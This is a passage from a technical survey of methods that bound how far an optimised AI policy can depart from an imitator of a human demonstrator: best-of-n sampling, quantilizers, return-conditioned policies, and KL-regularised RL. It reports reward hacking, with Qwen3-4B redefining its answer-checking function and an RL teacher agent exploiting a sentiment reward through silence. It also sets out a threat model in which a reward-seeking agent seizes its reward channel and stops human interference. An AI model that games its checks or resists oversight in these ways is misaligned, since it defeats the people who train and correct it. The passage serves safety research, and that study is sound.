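This is a bounded-factor guarantee relative to the imitator, with c equal to n. It holds for every event and every score, even one that an adversary designed. With n = 100, an event with a one-in-a-million chance can reach at most one in 10,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula for the probability of each response. The formula implies that the event gets closest to this limit when the score ranks it above everything else. If the score ranks it below everything else, the event occurs only if all 100 attempts contain it, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

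The same limit applies to outcomes people want. Best-of-100 produces the travel agency's one-in-a-million profit at most one time in 10,000. Getting it half the time would require about 693,000 samples. If half of such profits come from fraud, and the score favours neither fraudulent nor honest ones, the imitator would commit fraud about a quarter of the time with that many samples.

Researchers had long reported the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original one as exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, and one scores higher. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

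As in the earlier comparison of guarantees, a KL limit restricts rare events much less than a factor does. The table shows three facts about best-of-100, and how probable a one-in-a-million event could become if one knew only that fact. The ratio is the new probability of a response divided by its old one, averaged over what the new policy does. (It equals one plus the chi-squared divergence.)

| Known limit | Highest possible probability of the event |
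|---|---|
| KL divergence at most 3.6 | 31% |
| Average ratio at most 50.3 | 0.7% |
| No event more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage by the average ratio and proves that when the score is imperfect, the true quality of best-of-n responses can fall once n is too large. The paper's alternative penalises the chi-squared divergence by rejecting some samples, and it does not get worse as n grows. A policy with a limited average ratio belongs in the middle row of the table. If the average ratio is at most C, the new probability of an event B is at most √(C × I(B)).

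A softer version of best-of-n draws n attempts and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/λ), where the score lies between 0 and 1. No attempt's weight can be more than e^(1/λ) times another's, so the factor is at most e^(1/λ) as well as at most n. If e^(1/λ) is 10, the factor stays at or below 10 even with a million attempts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, as n grows, the result quickly approaches the ideal distribution, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by e^(score/λ) and rescaled. With e^(1/λ) = 10 and n = 100, the KL divergence of the ideal distribution from the actual one is at most 0.02.

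All these factors are relative to the imitator, and errors in imitation grow along with everything else. If the imitator guarantees I(B) ≤ c × D(B) + s, best-of-n guarantees only

P(B) ≤ n × c × D(B) + n × s.

With best-of-n, a slip whose probability s is one in a million becomes a one-in-10,000 slip when n is 100. Unlike conditioning on a rare outcome, best-of-n cannot make the slip the likely result unless n is about as large as 1/s.

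The same reasoning covers methods that keep drawing attempts until a stopping rule is met, then return one of them. The probability that the returned attempt contains B is at most the expected number of attempts that contain B, which is I(B) times the average number of attempts. Such a method can therefore multiply the probability of B by at most the average number of attempts. For example, retrying until an outcome O happens takes 1/I(O) attempts on average, which is also the largest factor by which conditioning on O can raise the probability of B.

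The system must be able to discard the attempts it doesn't select. The travel agency's imitator can draft 100 replies to a client and send one, but it cannot try out 100 years and keep the most profitable. In an environment that never restarts, the system has to score proposals before anyone acts on them.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that sets the factor directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's work, which appeared in 2016. A *quantilizer* ranks the demonstrator's actions by a score and keeps the highest-ranked ones whose probabilities under the demonstrator add up to q. It then picks among these in proportion to those probabilities. With q equal to 0.1, it acts as the demonstrator does in the tenth of cases where the demonstrator's action scores best.

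Every action that remains becomes at most 1/q times as likely, and so does every event that depends on a single choice. This is the same as conditioning on an outcome of probability q, except that the designer chooses q directly instead of choosing the outcome, so nobody can request an extremely rare outcome by accident.

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling make slightly different trade-offs. At a factor of 100, with no ties in the score, a quantilizer's choice beats a random attempt 99.5% of the time. Best-of-100 does so 99.0% of the time, which Beirami and colleagues prove is its upper limit. But the quantilizer has a higher KL divergence than best-of-100, at ln 100, or about 4.6. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes quantilizing a language model by sampling repeatedly and returning one of the top results, which makes the two methods nearly the same in practice.

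Taylor's argument for quantilizers concerns costs that the score leaves out. Suppose each action a has a hidden cost C(a) that is never negative, and the demonstrator's average hidden cost is k. The quantilizer's average is then

Σ Q(a) × C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × C(a) = k/q,

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of the action. If the travel agent's choices cause an average of $10 of unforeseen harm each, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most $100 per choice and a 0.01-quantilizer at most $1,000. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful.

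Taylor also proved that this is the best possible trade-off. In the worst case, an adversary sees the policy and then assigns the hidden costs, subject only to the demonstrator's average being k. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the cost on the action whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor, so the worst-case cost is k times that factor. For a given limit on the factor, a policy scores highest by raising the probabilities of the best actions to the limit and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. If the policy takes any action that the demonstrator never takes, the adversary can give that action an arbitrarily high cost without changing the demonstrator's average.

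*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the argument fails if actions can also have unlimited hidden benefits. Suppose the demonstrator takes two actions equally often, one with a hidden benefit of $1,000 and the other with a hidden cost of $1,000. Her average hidden cost is zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer takes only the harmful action if that action scores higher. When hidden benefits are unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee. The bound on each event's probability still holds, because it does not depend on how costs and benefits average out.

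### Whose actions the quantilizer ranks

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. If the heap holds 10,000 apples and the rotten one happens to look best, someone who takes the best-looking apple always gets the rotten one. Someone who picks at random from the best-looking 1% gets it one time in 100, and someone who picks at random from the whole heap gets it one time in 10,000.

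The argument depends on how often the base distribution produces harmful actions, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The cost bound depends on the average cost of the distribution that the quantilizer actually ranks. If that distribution comes from a learned imitator, the demonstrator's good record does not establish the bound. Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain disastrous action, but the imitator takes it by mistake one time in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer based on the demonstrator would never take that action, while one based on the imitator could take it up to one time in 10,000.

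An imitator that copies people exactly may still copy the wrong people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model trained on human text and prompted to write as a good person who wants to accomplish some task. The model might instead write as someone who mistakenly believes they are good, which still fits the prompt.

A related problem, raised in MIRI's summary, is that an agent that only needs to do well enough might build another program that pursues the score without limit. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if such delegation is very rare in the base distribution. But if the demonstrator would delegate one time in 1,000, and delegating earns the highest score, a 0.1-quantilizer delegates 1% of the time and a 0.001-quantilizer always does.

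Carey built quantilizers from recorded play by ranking the recordings by score and training a network to imitate only the top fraction. In a simulated hopping task, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation, although it learned from only about 38 of the 3,835 recordings. In a driving task and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, even though pinball was the only one of the three tasks to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that a trained network only approximates the ideal quantilizer, so it may not satisfy the guarantee.

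### Repeated choices

The factor 1/q applies to each use of a quantilizer. Suppose a scheme takes ten steps, and at each step the demonstrator makes the required choice one time in ten, independently of the other steps. Suppose also that the required choice always scores highest. The demonstrator completes the scheme with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The table shows how different methods change that probability.

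| Method | Probability of the whole scheme |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 1 in 10 billion |
| Best-of-10 on whole ten-step plans | At most 1 in a billion |
| 0.1-quantilizer on whole ten-step plans | At most 1 in a billion |
| Best-of-10 at every step | 1.4% |
| 0.1-quantilizer at every step | 100% |

Applying the quantilizer at every step has multiplied the probability by 10¹⁰, the full product of its ten factors. The probability of a harm that needs only one bad choice grows much less. If the demonstrator makes such a choice with probability one in a million at each step, whatever has happened before, a 0.1-quantilizer makes at least one such choice over ten steps with probability at most one in 10,000, about ten times the demonstrator's risk.

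Quantilizing whole plans avoids the product, but it requires a plan that specifies in advance what to do in every possible situation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this for worlds with finitely many states. It replaces the hidden cost with an unknown penalty in the reward, and describes an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time. Since the reward depends on the current state and action, harm from a combination of steps counts only if the state records those steps.

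Another objection is that quantilizing gives up too much performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation would significantly reduce performance because it restricts all of an agent's planning, and that the safeguard is probably not worth that loss. This seems right for results far outside the demonstrator's range. In one choice, a 0.01-quantilizer can make an outcome at most 100 times as likely as it is under the demonstrator, however valuable the outcome is. That is still enough to match the demonstrator's best month in a hundred.

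### Asking for a return

A different approach makes the desired result part of the input. Developers train a network on recorded histories to predict each action from the situation and the *return*, meaning the total reward that followed. They then enter a high return and let the network act. Upside-down reinforcement learning and the decision transformer work this way. *RvS* (2021) places them in a common framework with policies that take a goal as input instead of a return.

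*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that with unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy is the recorded player's policy conditioned on the requested return R, one action at a time. Conditioning can raise an action's probability by a factor of up to 1/P(R | situation), and no setting limits this factor. The user who requests R may not know how rare it is, and the same R may be common in one situation and very rare in another. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this result to several returns at once, so a user can request one for each objective. A combination of requested returns can be much rarer than any one of them.

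### Mistaking luck for skill

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a small gambling game to demonstrate another problem. The recorded player picks each of three actions, a safe one and two gambles, a third of the time. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time and otherwise loses 6, so it loses 2.5 on average. The other never pays exactly 1.

Now request a return of 1. Among the histories with that return, the safe action is twice as common as the gamble, because it always pays 1 and the gamble does so half the time. The policy therefore plays safe with probability 2/3 and gambles with probability 1/3. Its average return is

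(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17,

although playing safe every time would have earned exactly what the user requested. More data would not help, because the training examples for a return of 1 contain only the gambles that paid off.

The effect on rare disasters can be worse. Suppose a demonstrator takes a certain gamble one time in 1,000. Half the time it pays a return that no other action can match, and half the time it ruins her, so she is ruined one time in 2,000. A policy prompted with that return gambles every time and is ruined half the time. None of the histories with that return contains ruin, so inspecting them would not reveal the danger.

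Paster and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind reliably achieves a requested result only if the result carries no information about chance events in the environment. Their method, ESPER, sorts histories into groups so that knowing a history's group does not help a model predict what the environment will do next. It labels each group with its average return and trains the policy on those labels. In the gambling game, each group could contain the histories with one particular action, and ESPER would then label the losing gamble −2.5.

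ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0 in the gambling game, while a decision transformer earned at most −0.02. In a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game with random new tiles, ESPER reached the target tile 81% of the time and the decision transformer 57%. Training the decision transformer on all five million frames instead of 5% of them made no difference.

The theorem behind ESPER also restores a bound on the factor, though Paster and colleagues do not discuss this. If the groups carry no information about luck, the policy for a group reproduces exactly the distribution of histories in that group. The policy for a group that contains 10% of the demonstrator's histories can therefore make an event at most ten times as likely as it was under the demonstrator. In practice a network learns the groups, so the bound holds only to the extent that the network has removed luck from them.

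### Returns that the data hardly contain

Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of the return it is asked for. Suppose an episode has H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Let ε be the chance per step that the environment departs from its usual response, and p the probability that the demonstrator gets the requested return. If the request falls by the reward received after each step, the average shortfall is at most

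ε × (1/p + 2) × H².

In an environment with no randomness, ε is zero and the policy gets the return the user requests, as long as p is above zero. But small amounts of randomness matter when the requested return is rare. With ten steps and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1.2 for a return the demonstrator gets 10% of the time and 10.2 for one she gets 1% of the time. The maximum possible return is 10, so the second bound exceeds it.

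This bound assumes unlimited data. With limited data, rare returns are also hard to learn about, even in a deterministic environment. In another example from the same paper, an early choice leads to one of two branches. The better branch offers a reward of up to 1 per step, but the demonstrator takes the rewarded action there only 10% of the time. The worse branch offers at most 0.5 per step, and she takes the rewarded action there half the time. A total return of 5 is about 98 times as likely after entering the worse branch, so requesting 5 steers the policy into it. Only returns above half the number of steps favour the better branch, and with 20 steps, at most one episode in ten billion has such a return.

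Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested a similar case with a simulated point moving on a plane. The reward was +1 for each step in a goal region and −1 for each step in a larger ring around it, and the recorded behaviour was a random walk drifting towards one corner. A walk that reached the goal usually spent more steps in the ring than in the goal, so the data contained few positive returns, if any. Neither of the two return-conditioned methods learned to get a positive return. Both did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, which made good returns common enough to learn from.

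These methods also cannot, in general, join the good beginning of one history to the good ending of another, because they learn from each history's total reward. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the best histories in the data limit what the methods can achieve.

If the demonstrator never gets the requested return, conditioning on it is undefined. The network still produces an action, which depends on how it extrapolates from lower returns. A policy that fails to reach the requested return can still be unsafe. It may act as the demonstrator usually does or do something she never would, and the training objective doesn't determine which.

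### Calibrating the factor

Anyone using a quantilizer or best-of-n has to choose q or n, usually without knowing how much harm a given factor would allow. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data to choose the factor instead. The method starts with a safe policy and a second policy optimised in any way. It caps the optimised policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the capped probabilities to sum to one.

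Rescaling can make an action more than β times as likely as it is under the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy takes action a 99% of the time and b 1% of the time, while the optimised policy takes a 10% of the time and b 90%. With β equal to 10, the limited values are 0.1 for a and 0.1 for b. They sum to 0.2, so after rescaling each action has probability 1/2, and b is 50 times as likely as under the safe policy. In general, the largest possible factor is β divided by the sum before rescaling. This is also the average number of attempts needed to produce an action by rejection sampling from the safe policy.

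To choose β, the user specifies the highest average loss they will tolerate, such as a 20% rate of rule violations.

1. It takes records of what the safe policy did and whether each action broke a rule.
2. For a small β, it weights each record by how much more or less likely the limited policy would be to take that action. The weighted average estimates the limited policy's loss.
3. It adds an allowance for the next, unseen case, as if that case had the worst possible loss.
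4. It raises β step by step, and stops before the total exceeds the user's tolerance.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the resulting average loss exceeds the tolerance by at most a small term, provided replacing one record would hardly change the chosen β. The exact weights require too much computation, so their experiments use approximations.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a test problem that imitates protein design, where many sequences are infeasible. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. With a tolerance somewhat above 60%, it found slightly better sequences than it did without a limit, probably because it wasted fewer trials. So staying closer to a safe policy does not always reduce performance.

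However, the calibration controls an average, and the records are unlikely to contain a disaster that the safe policy causes one time in a billion. Only the factor limits the probability of such an event. A factor of 50 keeps that probability to at most one in 20 million in a single choice, provided the method uses the safe policy's own probabilities. If a learned imitator replaces the safe policy and wrongly gives an action a probability of one in a million, that probability can rise to one in 20,000.

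## Optimising reward within a fixed distance of a learned imitator

Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers limit how much more likely any event can become. Reinforcement learning (RL) on language models has usually relied on a looser limit. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, mostly by human writers, which makes it an imitator. They then train it further to earn reward, for example from a program that scores its answers, while limiting its KL divergence from the base model. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, a 2024 preprint that appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that if the base model is a Bayesian imitator, a policy can get nearly the highest possible reward within a moderate KL limit, however safe the demonstrator is.

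### How much a KL limit allows

Most developers use a penalty. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[reward] − β × KL(π‖base),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. As *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) recalls, the best such policy is the distribution that soft best-of-n sampling approaches, with β in place of λ: it multiplies each response's base probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. For rewards between 0 and 1, the factor on any event is again at most e^(1/β), but this is about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and about 10⁴³ when β is 0.01.

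Developers can instead cap the total divergence, measured in nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). If an event has a one-in-a-billion probability under the base model, a cap of 10 nats lets a policy raise that probability to about 52%, and a cap of 20 nats to about 97%.

These figures are relative to the base model, not the demonstrator, so the strength of the limit depends on how much probability the imitator gives to things the demonstrator would never do.

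### A cheap switch to seeking reward

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns an idealised imitator, Solomonoff induction, which is a Bayesian mixture of all computable models. Each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior weight. The imitator is conditioned on a trusted demonstrator's actions, and an agent now acts in her place. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, or that recognises x if x is an event.

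Suppose a simple event E happens for the first time. Then for any target v below the highest expected reward the agent could get, there is a policy π that is worth more than v and satisfies

KL(π‖imitator) < Δ × ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × p) + d.

Here U is the rule that computes total reward, p is the probability the mixture gave to the history so far, and d is a constant. The paper prints Δ/ln 2, which is about twice as large, but its proof gives the tighter bound.

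1. Take any model m of the demonstrator and write a variant of it. Until E happens, the variant does whatever m does. After that, it searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it.
2. The variant is at most Δ bits longer than m, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times m's.
3. Until E happens, m and its variant make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
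4. Every model has such a variant. When E happens, the variants together therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior weight.
5. From then on, the mixture gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio is at most Δ × ln 2, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

The last step uses the same inequality that prevents a Bayesian mixture from assigning too little probability to what the true demonstrator would do. The inequality also applies to every other program in the mixture, including those that behave unlike any demonstrator.

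Like the hostile models discussed earlier, the variants predict well until a chosen moment. They would hardly matter in plain imitation. If Δ is 200 bits, an imitator sampling from the mixture might follow one of them as rarely as once in 10⁶⁰ runs. But an agent trained for reward has an incentive to choose exactly this behaviour, and doing so increases its distance from the imitator by at most 139 nats over the rest of its life.

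Δ is plausibly a few hundred bits for simple events. A rule that adds up rewards is a very short program, and the constant d covers little more than a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The term K(v × p) is included because the search needs a target at which to stop. One can choose v so that v × p is simple. Even for a history with probability 2^(−1,000,000,000), specifying a target within 1% of the best possible value takes only about 50 bits, most of them for the exponent.

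The agent also doesn't have to switch at once. If nothing is urgent, it can copy the imitator, which uses none of its budget, until a simple unprecedented event happens, and then use the whole budget on the switch. A limit per token (a word or piece of a word) can therefore seem stricter than it is. An allowance of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 139 nats in about 1,400 tokens.

The theorem shows that policies with nearly the highest reward are within the allowed distance of the imitator, which is alarming only if such policies are dangerous. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that they often are. An agent that took control of its own reward would have to stop people from interfering in order to keep the reward at its maximum forever, and in some settings taking control may be the only way to get nearly the highest reward permanently.

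### Why more data hardly helps

A larger training set brings the imitator's predictions closer to the demonstrator's, but the bound in Theorem 1 does not depend directly on the amount of data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one and K(E) grows. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with the simplest one of your second month of life.

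Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses only the passage of time, since reaching step T is always unprecedented, and it is a simple event if T is a simple number.

Specifying 10ⁿ takes about log₂(n) bits, so squaring the number of steps so far adds about one bit to the description of the next power of ten. An agent with a trillion steps of history could therefore have a KL limit only about 0.7 nats higher than an agent with a million steps, for the same protection. The true growth is even slower, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

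However, the proposition puts no limit on how long the agent must wait, and the next power of ten may come long after any real system has stopped running. The practical danger comes from other kinds of simple events. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested whether part of this argument applies to real models, using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. In a written conversation, an RL agent wrote a teacher's lines and the unmodified Mixtral wrote a student's. After each student reply, a small classifier, DistilBERT, rated how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base policy from which they measured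 the agent's KL divergence.

They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but no setting worked well. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a hard limit into the policy. At each token, the policy mixes the agent's proposed distribution with Mixtral's, in a proportion that limits the divergence to a chosen share of the remaining budget. During training, they gradually raised the total budget for an episode from zero to either 10 or 20 nats.

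The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent turns are short enough to fit many into an episode. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very few additional nats. The agent also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode. With a limit of 10 nats, it did not have enough to change the spacing or ensure empty replies, but it still used nearly all of them to move towards silence, with moderate success.

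They then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Silent turns were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the episode came after the switch. This happened even though the longer episodes halved the divergence allowed per token, which might be expected to keep behaviour closer to Mixtral's.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts on two questions. The table shows which transcript it chose and how often, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

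| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agents | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agents | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

There were three runs with 20 nats and four with 10. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent learned to get much less reward than the others. This is defensible because the theory is about strong optimisers, but it leaves a quarter of the 10-nat runs out of the results.

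The experiment measures distance from Mixtral, but the theory is about distance from the people Mixtral imitates, which nobody can compute directly. However, e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agents were more than 10 nats from the human writers, though they stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not count such conversations.

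They also say which part of the theory they did not test. In the proof, a policy with nearly the highest reward is simple because a short program can search for it. Silence is probably the best policy for this reward, but it would be simple even if it earned nothing. The experiment supports the rest of the argument, which is that the base model leaves some probability for simple behaviour that its human sources rarely show, and RL can find this behaviour and make it dominant without moving far from the base model. Both the base model and the RL training were too weak to show the full failure, and the agents did not have to wait for an unprecedented event.

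### Measuring the distance from the pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but measuring it from the pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), which gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. Their Theorem 4 is that this limit is at least as strict as the same limit around the demonstrator herself, as long as the true model is in the top set. The proof takes one line. The pessimistic probability of an action is never above the demonstrator's, so dividing by it gives a ratio at least as large, and therefore

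KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrator).

The reward-seeking variants from Theorem 1 are still on the list, and some may enter the top set. But wrong models in that set can only block actions, as explained earlier, so the variants cannot make the KL divergence of the switch small. Any action that the true model rules out would make the divergence infinite.

This restores the limit that developers originally wanted, but that limit may still be loose. If the demonstrator would cause an accident one time in a billion, a 20-nat budget around her allows a policy to cause it 97% of the time. The budget protects strongly only against events that she would never cause, or would cause with a probability that is tiny compared with e^(−budget).

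The remedy also has drawbacks, the first being that the agent must sometimes refuse to act. Let θ be the probability that the pessimistic imitator would query at some step. The minimums then add up to 1 − θ, and any policy that always acts by itself uses at least ln(1/(1 − θ)) nats at that step. In the earlier example with three models, θ was 0.3, so each such step uses at least 0.36 nats. After 28 of them, a 10-nat budget would be gone, even if the agent had copied the demonstrator exactly. The agent must therefore be allowed to decline to act, and ideally a demonstrator can take over when it does.

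Cohen, Bengio and colleagues find it encouraging that the pessimistic imitator's queries become rare, but the theorem that shows this covers an imitator that queries with exactly probability θ. They also suggest giving zero reward to interrupted runs, which would encourage an agent to use its budget to act when the imitator would have queried. The agent would then learn less from the demonstrator, so the theorem does not automatically apply to it.

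Another drawback is that nobody can compute the pessimistic imitator for realistic models, so the remedy has not been tested in experiments. By its own account, the paper also "has no roadmap to A+ performance", though it expresses hope for results somewhat beyond human level. One reader gives the example of curing malaria by steps that no person might take, which a limit on distance from the demonstrator would rule out.

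### Handing over control at new events

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the problem with unprecedented events as a safeguard. Its agent maximises reward without an imitator or a KL limit. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects more of the same. But when a simple event happens for the first time, the data cannot rule out models in which every later reward is −L.

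If those models have a combined probability of q, the agent's expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1) × q. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's best expected reward is −1 or lower. If q is one in a million, an L of two million is enough to make the mentor take over.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant, the agent's own reward-seeking policy never causes E before a mentor has caused it. A similar theorem holds for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, but the new agent is simpler and has a proven rate at which its performance catches up with its best mentor's. If the mentors are short programs, E can be the event that the agent takes an action no mentor would take, and the theorem then rules out all such actions. Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as mirroring the central result of the earlier paper. A human mentor is not a short program,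 though, and the required L doubles with every bit of the mentor's description.

A large L also makes the agent hand over control more often. The expected number of steps at which the safety rule calls a mentor is at most

L × ln(1/w) / (1 − γ),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With L at two million, w at 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and γ at 0.99, this allows about 14 billion steps. The number is finite, so such steps eventually become rare, but the guarantee may be of little use to a real mentor.

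Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent is not computable and that it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, including results its mentors could not achieve. It might also build a successor that lacks the safeguard, and a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop that successor.

### KL penalties in current models

The 2024 preprint described all leading language models as RL agents with KL regularisation, but this has become less true. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work sometimes omits the penalty, citing the language model families GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3. *Wrong the Same Way* describes training with little or no KL term as common. Even the loose limit does not apply to models trained this way.

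Recent experiments test the penalty against *reward hacking*, in which a model gets reward without doing the intended task. *Steering RL Training* (2025) introduced a test in which Qwen3-4B, a small language model, earns reward for solving programming problems but can also earn it by defining its own version of the function that checks its answers. Before RL, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. It learned to hack within about 80 to 100 training steps, and after training it hacked 79% of the time.

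Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained the same model on this task with and without a KL penalty. They also tried a penalty that applies only under the model's default prompt, which differs from the RL task's prompt. The table gives results under the RL task's prompt.

| Training | Problems solved | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| RL without a penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
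| RL with the usual KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| RL with a KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The usual penalty stopped the hacking but also prevented most of the improvement. The penalty under the default prompt kept most of the improvement. But the differences in problems solved are uncertain because results varied by several percentage points between runs.

The formula for the best penalised policy helps explain why the hacking disappeared. It multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β), which preserves the odds between any two responses with the same reward. Qwen originally solved 38% of the problems and tried to hack about 0.09% of the time. If both kinds of response earn full reward, hacks should make up only about one in 400 rewarded responses at the optimum, whatever the value of β. But by the same rule, if the base model solved a much harder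 problem one time in a billion and hacked it one time in a million, 99.9% of the rewarded responses would be hacks. A KL penalty therefore gives least protection when people ask for results that the base model can hardly ever produce without hacking, as with conditioning on a rare outcome.

Actual training can also depart from this optimum. *Wrong the Same Way* found that training reinforced a wrong answer more when the checking program accepted it on many prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, which suggests that sharing parameters across prompts caused it.

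Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit. If the correct answers and the hacks that a checking program accepts swapped places, every reward, probability and gradient in the training record would stay the same. No method that uses only this record can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without risking a loss of correct answers. A KL penalty is such a method, because it restricts how far the policy moves without any information about which accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues avoid this limit by having someone check a sample of the accepted answers. Their result concerns worst-case guarantees, so it is consistent with the penalty working well for Qwen, whose hacks happened to be rare at the start.

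Other methods also use the base model to reduce hacking, but without limiting the KL divergence of the model's responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises changes in the model's predictions of the words in the prompt, but not changes in its responses. This kept hacking below 3% on three tasks where it reached up to 100% under ordinary training. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses the base model to calibrate the reward itself, which reduced hacking even with no KL penalty. A talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, reports that another way of keeping a policy close to a reference policy outperformed the usual regularisation in five realistic environments. However, a low rate of hacking on such tasks provides little evidence about disasters that a demonstrator would cause less than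 one time in a million.

Theorem 1 assumes a careful Bayesian imitator that keeps many possibilities open in a new situation. Real imitators can also fail in the opposite way, by becoming overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports this in neural networks trained to imitate experts on simulated robot tasks. In situations far from the demonstrations, the spread of the networks' predicted actions shrank almost to zero, even where the predictions were poor.

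This makes the penalty for any departure from the imitator very large. If the agent and the imitator each choose a number from a normal distribution with the same spread, and their averages differ by 1, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats when the standard deviation is 1 and 50 nats when it is 0.1. The penalty then pulls the agent towards the imitator's bad guess and makes training unstable. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain far from its data, and their agents learned much better. But greater uncertainty in new situations also reduces the penalty for unusual actions, which the reward-seeking policies in Theorem 1 exploit.

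## Doing better than the demonstrator without leaving the bound

In the 2021 discussion of the pessimistic imitator, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi accepted that a close enough copy of a safe person should be safe, but objected that it cannot do much better than the person. He argued that if any other method can produce superhuman AI, developers will have a massive incentive to abandon imitation, and its guarantees will protect nobody. Cohen agreed completely. He considers intelligent agency to consist of prediction and planning, and the pessimistic imitator to be a method for prediction only.

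Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers improve an imitator's results, but they can multiply the probability of any event by up to a known factor. Developers can also get more out of an imitator without scoring its work, by running it faster or in many copies, training it on a person who already has imitators to help her, or removing the random mistakes it has copied.

### Speed and copies

Copies of a good imitator of the travel agent could together do far more than she can, even though each copy does only what she would do. They could serve a thousand agencies at once, or spend a hundred hours on one itinerary.

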